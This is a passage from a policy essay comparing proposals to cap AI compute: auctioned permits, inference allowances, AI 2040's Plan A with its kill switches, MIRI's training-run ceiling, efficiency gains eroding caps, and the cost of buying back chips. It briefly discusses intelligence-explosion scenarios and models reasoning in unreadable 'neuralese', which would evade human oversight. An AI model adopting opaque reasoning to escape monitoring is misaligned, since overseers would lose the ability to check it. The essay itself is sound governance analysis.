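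Christoph expects permit auctions to raise money, some of which could pay for audits and testing in countries that now lack them. Selling the first permits would avoid rewarding the companies that already use the most compute. The cap applies to a set period, so the regulator could lower it for the next period by selling fewer permits. This works only if permits expire or developers can't save too many, and Christoph leaves those rules undecided.

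### Free allowances for inference

*AI Cap-and-Trade*, by Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi, proposes a cap on inference. Bornstein and Bedi mainly want to reduce the energy AI uses and help smaller companies compete. They estimate that OpenAI needs roughly 10²⁷ FLOP a year to answer 2.5 billion prompts a day. That is about ten times the American thresholds, which count only training.

Companies above a certain size would get free allowances each year, under a formula borrowed from carbon markets:

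allowances = FLOP used × benchmark × assistance factor

The benchmark is a standard amount of energy per operation. The assistance factor is normally 1, but a government could raise it for a company that uses clean power or lower it for one that broke the rules. Companies could sell spare allowances or save them for later years. Bornstein and Bedi want to give allowances away because they fear that companies would otherwise move abroad.

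Suppose the benchmark is one unit of energy per unit of computing. A company that does 100 units of computing gets 100 allowances. If its chips and software need only 80 units of energy, it can sell the other 20. The next year it doubles its computing to 200 units and gets 200 allowances. Its energy use also doubles, from 80 to 160 units, and it can now sell 40 allowances.

The formula therefore doesn't limit the total number of allowances. If companies' computing grows by 50 per cent a year and the government tightens the benchmark by 10 per cent, the number of allowances grows by 35 per cent. Bornstein and Bedi distinguish cap-and-trade from credit programmes, which reward companies for beating a standard and let total emissions rise as new companies enter. By that distinction, their scheme is more like a credit programme.

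They do offer a proof that companies would compute less. In their model, a company that uses *x* FLOP suffers a loss of *x*^(−*k*) from imperfect performance, where *k* is a positive constant, and pays a cost *a* for each FLOP. Without a scheme it does best by choosing

*x* = (*k* / *a*)^(1/(*k*+1))

If it can sell the right to a FLOP at a price *b*, each FLOP it uses also costs it a sale. Its best choice becomes

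*x* = (*k* / (*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1))

which is always smaller. With *k* = 1, *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.03, use falls from 10 to 5. The number of free allowances does not appear in the result. It determines how much the company buys or sells, but not how much it computes.

The proof assumes that allowances have a positive price. Suppose every company is like the one above and gets allowances for 10 FLOP. At a price of 0.03, each company wants to use 5 and sell 5, and none wants to buy. The price therefore falls to zero, and every company goes back to using 10. To keep the price at 0.03, the government would have to issue allowances for only 5 FLOP per company. Compute use therefore falls only if the supply of allowances is limited, as it is in the European carbon market.

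The proof also treats a company's allowances as fixed, whereas the allocation formula ties them to its use. If each FLOP used earns the right to *c* FLOP, the cost of using one more becomes *a* + *b*(1 − *c*). For a company as efficient as the benchmark, *c* is 1 and the scheme has no effect on its use. For a company that beats the benchmark, *c* might be 1.2. At the same prices, its cost per FLOP falls to 0.004 and its best level of use rises to about 15.8, more than it would use with no scheme. A delay in granting the extra allowances would weaken this effect, because a company will value them less if it has to wait for them. The paper mentions the European practice of using a two-year average of output.

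The scheme could still make computing more efficient, because a company that cuts the energy needed for each operation has more allowances to sell. The benefit to small companies is less certain. A start-up that beats the benchmark by 20 per cent and does one unit of computing can sell 0.2 allowances, while an equally efficient large company that does 1,000 units can sell 200.

### Auctioned permits to build chips

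The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. It is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan a recommendation and says the agreement delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040.

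*Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the project, explains how the two governments would count chips in order to cap them. They would take joint control of new chips by ordering the few companies that design and make them to supply only licensed customers. They would trace existing chips through sales records, which the project estimates would locate 98.5 per cent of them. All these chips would go to data centres that both countries could inspect.

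In the story, countries later limit growth in their production of compute and robots to a factor of four each year. The American cap in 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents and 80 million robots. Governments sell permits to build them to the highest bidder, and the buyers can trade them freely. A permit for one robot costs around $200,000. (According to Rodriguez and Cox, countries would use the scheme to hold growth to one doubling a year, but this seems to mean growth of the economy.)

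A cap that quadruples every year is loose, but a government could tighten it a great deal by selling fewer permits. If production quadruples every year, the newest year's chips make up about three-quarters of all chips ever built. A government that sold no permits for a year would therefore end that year with about a quarter of the chips it had planned for, without taking anything from anyone. Selling fewer permits would not reduce the number of chips already installed, however, and the danger from a given stock of chips may grow over time.

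The permits cover new construction, so companies could apparently keep chips they owned before the agreement without buying permits. If permits made new chips much more expensive, old chips would gain value too, giving their owners a large windfall. The exemption would also give companies the usual reason to stock up before the agreement.

A builder uses up a permit by building the chip, much as a power station uses up a carbon allowance by emitting. The chip remains, but Plan A makes owning it conditional. If the agreement breaks down, the rival country uses kill switches to destroy the compute built under it, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, said in an interview on Reserve's podcast, *Buying Into the Singularity*, that this was maybe the most controversial part. He argued that without it, a failed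 agreement would leave the world with more chips than before and a faster race. Builders who believed their chips might be destroyed would pay less for permits, as buyers do for any right that a government may cancel.

The public would receive the auction money as a "Citizen's Dividend", though a small group would still own the chips and robots. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, by Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, treats this arrangement as equivalent to a tax on capital that pays for a basic income. They think permits would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because companies would have to pay before building anything.

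The story in *Introducing Plan A* includes a dividend of $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for steep falls in prices. These figures rest on forecasts of economic growth far beyond anything in history, so they are weak evidence of what an auction would raise. But selling even one-tenth of the 80 million robot permits at $200,000 each would raise $1.6 trillion, or about $4,700 for every American.

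A dividend could make the cap popular, since voters would receive the revenue from selling scarce permits, but it could also make them want a higher cap. Suppose a government sells 100 permits at $10 and raises $1,000. If it sells 150 and the price falls only to $8, it raises $1,200 and everyone's dividend rises by a fifth. In other markets, the companies that hold rights lobby over the cap. Under Plan A, the whole electorate might join them, and this is more likely because the dividend in the story is tied to compute.

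The plan also has to specify which chips count. Ordinary computers and games consoles contain processors that someone could in theory collect and use for AI. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says that Plan A would leave consumer hardware alone at first. If production were heading towards about double the present level, governments might require permits for it, or require manufacturers to redesign the chips so that nobody could train AI on them. They could also combine the two, letting companies make unlimited numbers of the redesigned chips.

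Semafor reported that some supporters of faster AI development rejected Plan A when it came out because they don't believe superintelligent AI would inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo replied that his group were "not exactly de-growthers". The growth in their story is far faster than today's. Someone who thinks AI is too dangerous to build soon might object that a cap this loose gives up most of the benefit of having one.

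### A ceiling on each training run

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned about superintelligence, wants a much stricter agreement. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors would monitor those runs.

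At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s could do 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, and ten could do 10²² in the same time. The draft would also require anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen chips would need about 18 days to reach the lower limit and five years to reach the upper one, so a hidden group of that size would pose little risk of a forbidden run.

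This limits the compute used in each run but not the total. If officials approved 50 runs of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, developers would together use 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That may not matter to MIRI, whose main fear is a single very capable model. Fifty small models may be much less dangerous than one model trained with the same total compute.

The draft also creates very little that a government might have to buy back. An approval covers one run and gives its holder no claim to another, so nobody could build up a valuable stock of approvals or sell them to a newcomer who would later fight to keep them. The companies might well demand compensation, though, for chips they still owned but could no longer use for their most profitable purpose.

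MIRI's researchers accept that their agreement would have major drawbacks. People would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would lose money. Inspections could expose secrets, and the agreement could give authoritarian governments some new opportunities. The researchers consider these drawbacks smaller than the risks of a race to superintelligence. Someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely, or easy to control, would weigh them differently.

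### Limits on how companies use their compute

Other proposals would restrict how compute is used, rather than how much there is. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggests identifying the kinds of automated AI research most likely to cause severe harm and setting a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving customers or developing new applications.

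Limiting only risky research would cost companies less than capping all compute, because their chips could keep earning money from other work. But it would require inspectors who can tell risky research from other computing. It also wouldn't give companies rights to shares of an overall total, so any number of them could each expand their research up to the threshold.

Dean and Larsen propose that companies use no more than 15 per cent of their compute to make AI more capable, which would give each company a kind of right. A company with a million chips could use 150,000 for this purpose, and if it bought another million, it could use 300,000. The limit would therefore favour companies with many chips and give them a reason to buy more. To keep total research compute from growing, a government would have to lower the percentage as the number of chips rose, or replace it with a fixed quantity.

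### Dividing a cap between countries

An international cap also needs a rule for dividing the total between countries, and each country's share could vary greatly depending on the rule. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute. Dividing a cap of 1,000 units in proportion to past holdings would therefore give the United States about 750 units, while dividing it in proportion to population would give the United States about 40 and China about 170. If only those two countries joined the agreement, dividing the cap by population would give China roughly four-fifths of it.

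The argument for assigning rights by past holdings is that a country with most of the chips has the most to lose and may refuse any other rule. This is the usual argument for grandfathering, and it is stronger between countries because no higher authority can force the largest user to accept a cap. The argument for assigning rights by population is that AI affects everyone, and people in a country that adopted the technology late have no less claim to it. But unlike water, compute doesn't need to be near the people who use it. Someone in Kenya can use a model that runs in Ireland, so a country with a small share of the chips could still get much of the benefit.

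Access of this kind depends on the goodwill of whoever controls the chips, as the Diffusion Rule showed. The *Blueprint* argues that a group of "bridge powers", countries outside the leading two, should jointly build their own frontier models to protect their sovereignty and economies. A cap based on past holdings would leave them little room to build these models. They would have to buy rights from the United States, which might not want to sell.

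Countries that expected such a cap would have a reason to install more compute before the count, just as farms have a reason to expand before a base year. Suppose the cap equals the world's present compute. A country with a share *s* of the total gains a right to about 1 − *s* units for each extra unit it installs before the count. That is 0.25 units for the United States, which has 75 per cent, and 0.95 units for a country with 5 per cent.

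The positions are partly reversed for robots. China installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots, so a rule based on past holdings would favour it, and American negotiators would probably object. This might help an agreement that covers both chips and robots, because each country could accept the rule where it is behind in return for the same rule where it is ahead. The talks might also take longer, since negotiators would have to define robots as well as chips.

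Plan A puts more weight on the pace of change than on the starting shares. The two countries would raise the limit on AI capabilities at the same rate and at the same time. *Introducing Plan A* argues that China would agree partly because it is behind and an enforced tie is better than losing. Both countries would also limit AI-based economic growth, because a small difference in growth rates soon becomes a large difference in power. If two economies start equal and one grows by 150 per cent a year and the other by 100 per cent, the first will be about nine times as large as the second after ten years.

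When two countries' compute grows at the same rate, the absolute gap between them widens. If one has five units and the other has one, and both grow fourfold, they end up with 20 and 4, and the gap grows from 4 units to 16. A limit on the rate of growth is a form of grandfathering, because it preserves the ratio that existed when it began. China might therefore accept equal limits on what its models can do but refuse equal growth in the number of chips that run them.

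Under Plan A, other countries follow the rules as observers with almost no vote. In return, they get data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. Christoph's plan would instead spend auction money in some of those countries. Neither plan gives them a secure right to a share of total compute, which the bridge powers would probably want.

However the rights are divided, a treaty that stated each country's right as a percentage of the total would be easier to tighten than one that listed quantities, because countries could lower the total without renegotiating their shares.

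| Proposal | What it limits | Who gets the first rights | How the total changes | How rights end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule (rescinded) | Chip exports to most countries outside a group of close allies | Each country, in equal amounts | US officials revise the allocations | Allocations covered 2025 to 2027 |
| Christoph | Compute for high-stakes training, weighted by risk | Developers that buy permits | The regulator sets a cap for each period; actual compute also depends on the multipliers | Not specified |
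| *AI Cap-and-Trade* | Energy for inference, relative to a benchmark | Large users, free, in proportion to their computing | Rises with computing, falls as the benchmark tightens | Companies use, sell or save their yearly allowances |
| Plan A | Production of compute and robots | The highest bidders; owners of existing chips apparently keep them | Up to fourfold growth a year | Builders use up permits; compute built under the deal is destroyed if it fails |
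| MIRI's draft agreement | The size of each training run | Developers that get approval for medium-sized runs | No fixed total | Each approval ends with its run |

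## Why a fixed compute cap loosens over time

AI developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation their chips perform, so the safe amount of compute falls over time. A regulator could set the right cap, issue the right number of permits, and still have an over-allocated system a year later. The amount that states could safely take from the Colorado River also fell after they had divided the water, but that took decades.

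### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a starting date. If developers may use *C* operations and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then

effective compute after *t* years = *C* × *g*^*t*

Suppose a law limits training runs to 10²⁶ FLOP and *g* is 3. After three years, a run at the limit produces a model that would have needed 27 times as much compute, or 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, when the law passed. To hold effective compute constant, the regulator has to lower the physical limit to

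limit after *t* years = *C* / *g*^*t*

which is about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three years. If the regulator has instead issued rights to a total amount of compute, it has to remove a fraction 1 − 1/*g* of the remaining rights every year.

| Yearly gain (*g*) | Rights to remove each year | A 10²⁶ FLOP limit after three years | Growth in effective compute over three years if the limit never changes |
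|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 8 times |
| 3 | 67% | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 27 times |
| 6 | 83% | 4.6 × 10²³ | 216 times |
| 10 | 90% | 10²³ | 1,000 times |
| 20 | 95% | 1.3 × 10²² | 8,000 times |
| 60 | 98% | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 216,000 times |

Governments have rarely shrunk a cap anywhere near this fast. The European carbon cap falls by 4.4 per cent of a fixed base each year from 2028, and Australia took about 12 years to recover a fifth of the surface water rights in the Murray–Darling Basin. Expiring rights would need a term of 18 months or less to allow a 67 per cent cut in the first year, because if rights end at an even pace over *T* years, only 1/*T* of them end in that year. At *g* = 6, the longest workable term is about 14 months.

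A regulator could also set the first cap well below the safe level and leave it fixed. If the cap starts at one twenty-seventh of the safe level, effective compute reaches the safe level in three years at *g* = 3, less than two years at *g* = 6, and little more than one year at *g* = 20.

These figures assume that society can safely tolerate the same level of AI capability every year. Better defences, for example against cyberattacks, could raise that level. If the amount of effective compute society could safely tolerate doubled each year and *g* were 3, the regulator would need to remove only a third of the remaining rights each year.

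*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that thresholds go out of date for the same reason. But a regulator can lower a threshold without taking permits from anyone.

### How fast efficiency improves

Researchers agree that efficiency is improving quickly but not on how quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, collects the main estimates in its essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The standard estimate is from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from a large body of data. Ho and colleagues (2025) used a score that combines several benchmarks. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) questioned the statistics behind such estimates and made their own estimates. The highest figures are in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

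| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pre-training | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pre-training | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| MIRI (2025) | Matching the abilities of earlier models, 2023 to 2025 | 16 or 60, depending on the averaging | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 |
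| Epoch AI's essay | All training, including later refinement | 10 | 2 to 50 |

For each of a range of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, MIRI found the first model to reach the score, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. A line through each score's models shows how fast the required compute fell. The median line implies a 16-fold fall a year, and an average with subjective weights gives about 60-fold.

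The lines range from a twofold gain a year to almost 30,000-fold. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that this spread makes the method unreliable. He also suspected that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which would exaggerate the gains. But he agreed that 3 is too low for this kind of progress. MIRI's central guess was that the compute needed for one benchmark score would fall 20-fold in the year to September 2026, while Shah's was about 13-fold.

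MIRI's full analysis also compares two models from the same Chinese series. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, training would become about 40 times more compute-efficient each year, though a single pair of models is weak evidence.

All these estimates rely on poor data. Developers often don't publish how much compute they used, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years. According to the Epoch AI essay, one of its author's own estimates may be far too high because it assumed that every company had equally good software at any given time. A regulator would have to set a cap knowing only that it should probably shrink by between 50 and 98 per cent a year, based on the essay's 2- to 50-fold range.

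### Catching up and moving ahead

MIRI measured catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model. Frontier progress is the improvement in what the most advanced developers can achieve with a given amount of compute. Catch-up progress can be faster because followers know the goal is possible and can train on the leader's output, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of a larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the compute used to train that model. But distillation doesn't help a developer get ahead of the best existing model.

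The rate a regulator should use therefore depends on the purpose of the cap. The catch-up rate matters for keeping a known dangerous ability away from people with few chips, and the frontier rate for preventing anyone from building a model more capable than today's. An agreement that lowers the limit on new training but leaves older, larger models in use, as MIRI's draft does, has to deal with both. Developers could train small models on the older models' output and improve them at the catch-up rate until they were as capable as the older ones.

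Some efficiency gains are also much larger at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, though this goes five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. If gains depend on scale, developers who can't run large models will miss many of them.

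A tight cap may also slow the discovery of better algorithms. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. So *g* probably depends on *C*, and after a sharp cut in compute the cap may loosen more slowly than the table suggests. This effect could be weaker for improvements from better training data, which may account for much of the recent progress.

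AI could also speed up the research itself. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software, which makes them better at improving it further. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research group Forethought, argues that if this can happen through software alone, limits on hardware won't prevent a sudden jump in capability. Progress accelerates if doubling all the research effort to date more than doubles software efficiency, and fades if efficiency less than doubles. Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. The Epoch AI essay predicts that compute will be a strong bottleneck but still gives about a 15 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold software gain in a single year, which no schedule of yearly cuts could offset.

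### MIRI's case for restricting research

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a limit on compute can't last unless governments also restrict research into better algorithms, for three reasons. First, ordinary progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, on the older estimate. Second, progress sometimes comes in jumps, and the transformer alone was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Third, researchers might find a different approach to AI that needs far less compute.

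Ordinary progress alone would undermine MIRI's inspections. If the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities has to fall by a factor of three each year, it reaches a single chip in about two and a half years. At a factor of ten, it takes 14 months. Scher and colleagues say governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers, and consider this wrong even if it worked.

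Research limits would also let a regulator take fewer permits from companies. If the limits reduced *g* from 3 to 1.1, the regulator would have to remove 9 per cent of permits each year instead of 67 per cent.

Under the draft, inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, such as those on a list of algorithms that predate the agreement. Governments would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work. The draft would still allow research on narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

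MIRI concedes that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Algorithms are also much harder to police than chips. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, so the list of approved methods doesn't cover them. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that it is a gamble to assume illicit research won't make superintelligence possible with so little compute.

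Ordinary progress loosens a compute cap even without a sudden breakthrough. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* doubts that the restrictions are necessary, and argues that sudden leaps to designs that need little compute have been rare and that people have long tried to copy the brain's design without success. This is a reasonable reply to the fear of a sudden breakthrough, but it doesn't address ordinary progress.

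The restrictions could also do harm. Governments could abuse the power to track researchers and decide what they may study, and a ban might stop work that would have made AI safer. Scher and colleagues answer that an unrestricted race could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology. That risk depends on superintelligence being close and controllable by its owners, and MIRI itself doubts that anyone could control it.

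A regulator could probably rely on a low starting cap and accept some loosening if the pause lasted about a year. Over ten years, even a threefold yearly gain would multiply effective compute by about 59,000, so the regulator would need to slow research as well or keep cutting the cap until almost nothing was left.

### What training limits miss

A limit on training runs also leaves developers free to get more from a finished model by using more inference compute. They can let the model reason at length before it answers, have it try many times and keep the best result, or run thousands of copies together. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that early reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length, gained about as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute.

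Suppose a company's chips can do 10²⁶ FLOP a year and the law limits each training run to 10²⁴. One run at the limit uses 1 per cent of the company's annual capacity, and the company can use the rest to run the model. If a normal answer takes 10¹⁵ FLOP, the company can produce about 100 billion answers a year, or a billion answers that each use 100 times as much compute. It could double that output by doubling its chips, without breaking the training limit.

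The cost of inference limits some uses more than others. MIRI's full analysis cites research in which AI developed working cyber exploits for about $24 each, a trivial sum for a serious attacker. Shah replied that inference costs do matter for the hardest tasks that models can currently do profitably. If so, a cap on all chips would limit those uses in a way that a cap on training would not.

But a cap on all chips loosens too. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated that better algorithms cut the cost of running models at a given level of performance by a factor of about three a year. At that rate, a fixed stock of chips that can run a million copies of a model today could run 27 million equally capable copies in three years.

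Scher and colleagues want to stop training before anyone builds a model that could cause a catastrophe. Once such a model exists, governments would also have to control inference, which would require much more intrusive inspections.

### Plan A's growing stock of chips

From about 2030, the AI Futures Project's Plan A would have governments mostly hold *g* down and let *C* grow, rather than lower a compute cap. Companies could still look for better algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which ones were too dangerous to use.

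Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, compares this to holding back a fire while filling the city with dry wood. By his reading of the plan, the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. He cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the agreement broke down, then

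speed-up = 5^(number of tenfold increases)

The speed-up is 5², or 25, in 2033 and 5⁴, or about 600, in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The 2040 figure is uncertain even on the plan's own assumptions. Davidson uses the middle of the plan's range for growth in the late 2030s, and the full range gives a speed-up of about 240 to 1,600.

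The banned algorithms would add to the danger, because a country that broke the agreement could start using all of them at once. Restricted chips might come into use at the same time, much as latent water rights can all be activated together. More companies and countries would also own enough chips to start an intelligence explosion alone.

A year's progress probably can't fit into a day, though, because some steps take a fixed time, as one reader pointed out in the discussion of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. More chips won't shorten an experiment that needs a week to give a result. Suppose a tenth of the year consists of such steps. If everything else speeds up 25-fold, the explosion takes about 50 days, and with a 600-fold speed-up it still takes 37. On that assumption, most of the extra danger would come from the first few years of chip growth. Even 37 days would leave governments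 very little time to respond.

If the agreement breaks down, the plan relies on each country's threat to destroy the other's chips. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and would need regular coded messages from China to keep running. China's would be in Canada, under the same arrangement with the United States. Davidson doubts that either country could detect cheating and destroy the other's chips within days, and doubts even more that it would choose to. If the United States cheated in 2040, China would have to give up its own data centres to destroy the American ones. Both countries would keep some older chips in storage, but China's compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth. The two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

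Supporters of Plan A also reply that larger models may be easier to oversee, which Davidson largely accepts. Developers with plenty of compute can use big models that reason in ordinary language, but a shortage gives them more reason to use smaller models that reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people can't read. Their other reply is that researchers would spend the 2030s learning how to make AI safe, so an explosion in 2040 might be much faster than one in 2030 but start with AI systems that people understand much better.

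How much these replies matter depends on how dangerous the world would be without the plan. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is *d* with no agreement, *h* if the agreement holds and *b* if it breaks down. Plan A reduces the risk only if

chance of breakdown < (*d* − *h*) / (*b* − *h*)

With invented values of 10 per cent for *d*, 2 per cent for *h* and 40 per cent for *b*, the plan is worthwhile only if the chance of a breakdown is below 21 per cent. Raising *d* to 50 per cent and *b* to 70 per cent lifts that threshold to 71 per cent. More chips raise *b*, while better knowledge of AI safety lowers it, and nobody has good evidence on which effect is larger. Davidson, who is sympathetic to the plan overall, similarly argues that someone who already expects disaster loses little from a faster explosion, but someone who expects no explosion at all could lose a great deal.

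### Which choice is easier to reverse

Davidson's alternative is to stop building chips and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. He isn't sure this is safer, but he argues that it leaves governments more options. If software progress turns out to be dangerous, they can switch to building chips. But if they build the chips first and then find they can't police them, they will have to destroy data centres and factories worth enormous sums.

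The history of other resources supports his point about chips. The Texas legislature raised the cap on the Edwards Aquifer after finding that existing permits exceeded the limit, and Australian governments paid extra for irrigation upgrades to avoid buying water outright. Owners of AI data centres would have far more money at stake than pecan growers or rice farmers, and could lobby harder.

Davidson is less convincing about software. A government can add chips later, but it can't remove what researchers have learned. Suppose efficiency improves by a factor of 1.5 a year for five years, and officials then decide that the new models are too hard to control. The officials can forbid the new algorithms in the data centres they inspect, but a secret project with 1,000 chips could use those algorithms to do what would have taken about 7,600 chips at the start. Davidson recognises that software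 is more likely than hardware to leak to secret projects, and he suggests improving security and using algorithms that work well only on very large or specialised systems. These measures might slow the spread but probably wouldn't stop it.

Plan A has this problem too, since it requires companies to publish their algorithms. It has an advantage only if they discover fewer dangerous algorithms than they would if software were the only way to improve AI. That seems plausible but is hard to predict, because companies with many more chips could also run many more experiments.

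Pausing both chip production and algorithm research would keep the most options open, since governments could later permit either. It would also sacrifice the most in useful AI and in safety research that needs large models. The longer the pause lasted, the more time a secret project would have to catch up.

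## What retiring AI compute would take

If a compute cap turns out too high, a government could retire companies' permission to train models, the chips they train on, or the data centres that house and power the chips. These often belong to different companies, and retiring one leaves the others in place. Buying every AI chip in the world would cost at least half a trillion dollars and perhaps several trillion, and the models already trained on them would still exist.

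### Permission, chips and sites

Retiring the permission to train costs chip owners the least, because the chips can still run existing models. If a chip earns $10,000 a year in training and would earn $9,000 answering questions, its owner loses only $1,000 a year. The gap between training and other earnings may be small now, since most major AI companies say they want more chips than they can get.

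Developers could lose much more, depending on whether their rivals stop too. Suppose two developers each plan to spend $10 billion on a new model that would bring in $6 billion of new business. If only one of them trains a model, it also takes $9 billion of business from the other. A developer that stops alone saves $10 billion but loses $15 billion of business, so it would want at least $5 billion to stop. If both stop, each saves $10 billion and gives up only $6 billion, so neither needs to be paid. The Bering Sea trawler owners gained in a similar way when they stopped racing for fish. Real developers may expect far more than $6 billion of new business, in which case even a joint halt would be expensive.

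Buying the chips stops training and inference on them, but leaves the buildings and power supply available for new chips. An owner who received $31,000 for an H100 could use the money to buy more than two H100-equivalents of new capacity at the late-2026 price estimated below. A chip buyback with no limit on new purchases could therefore increase total compute.

Buying a data centre's site slows rebuilding because the owner loses its grid connection. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and a data centre needs roughly 2 to 2.5 times the rated power of its chips because of cooling and other equipment. A million H100s would therefore need about 1.4 to 1.75 gigawatts, or around 5 per cent of New York State's peak demand. A company might wait years to replace a connection that large. The government could sell the connection to a factory or a town and recover part of what it paid, much as the Federal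 Communications Commission did with television frequencies. But the old owner would still have the chips and could move them elsewhere.

A chip buyback is also prone to slippage. Epoch AI finds that the top AI labs don't use much of the world's AI compute. Google and Meta, for example, run large numbers of chips to choose advertisements and recommend content. If only a fifth of the chips a government bought had been training advanced models, it would have paid for five chips to stop one chip's worth of training. The sellers' rivals could then replace even that fifth by moving other chips into training.

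### What the chips would cost

Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,250 each. At that price, a million H100s would cost about $31 billion for the hardware alone.

Newer chips deliver the same computing power for less money. Based on the estimated costs in Epoch AI's table of sales, chips sold in the third quarter of 2024 averaged about $22,000 per H100-equivalent, excluding one Amazon chip with no listed price. Performance per dollar doubles about every two and a half years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. On that trend, an H100-equivalent would cost about $13,000 by late 2026.

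The number of chips is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. In a later correction, Epoch AI described 1 million as around 5 per cent of the total, which implies about 20 million. Both figures rest on sales up to about the end of 2025. The total tripled that year, so 10 to 13 million were added. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued through 2026, companies would add another 25 to 33 million, bringing the total to 40 to 53 million by the end of the year.

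Chip prices leave out servers, buildings and power equipment. The middle and high estimates below assume that these cost as much as the chips.

Lost profit is harder to estimate. The market price of a chip already reflects the profit that buyers expect from it, as the price of a taxi medallion did, so paying owners for both the chip and the lost profit could mean paying twice. But an owner who can't get a replacement loses more than the market price, and may also have promised the chip's output to a customer. For lost profit, the middle estimate assumes an extra 10 per cent of the cost of the equipment and buildings for each of three years, and the high estimate assumes 20 per cent.

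| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 40 million | 45 million | 53 million |
| Price of each | $13,000 | $13,000 | $31,250 |
| Chips | $520 billion | $585 billion | $1,660 billion |
| Servers, buildings and power | None, because owners reuse them | $585 billion | $1,660 billion |
| Lost profit and contracts | None beyond the market price | $350 billion | $1,990 billion |
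| Total | $0.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $5.3 trillion |

Nvidia's sales suggest that the lower chip price is closer to what owners paid. In October 2025 the company reported $500 billion of expected orders for its two newest generations of chips over 2025 and 2026, according to the Institute for Progress. Nvidia supplies more than 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, so a total of $600 billion to $800 billion across all chipmakers seems plausible. At the higher price of $31,250 each, the world's chips would have cost more than $1.2 trillion.

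Few governments would want to buy every chip. Retiring a third of the chips in the middle estimate, or 15 million H100-equivalents, would cost $390 billion for the chips and everything around them, before any payment for lost profit. The price would probably rise as the government bought, because the remaining chips would become scarcer. At the 2026 rate of production, manufacturers could replace all 15 million in five to seven months, so a government would have to limit new chips before it bought old ones.

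### A few large owners

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A government that wanted to retire more than 29 per cent of the total would have to buy from at least one of them, even if every other owner sold everything.

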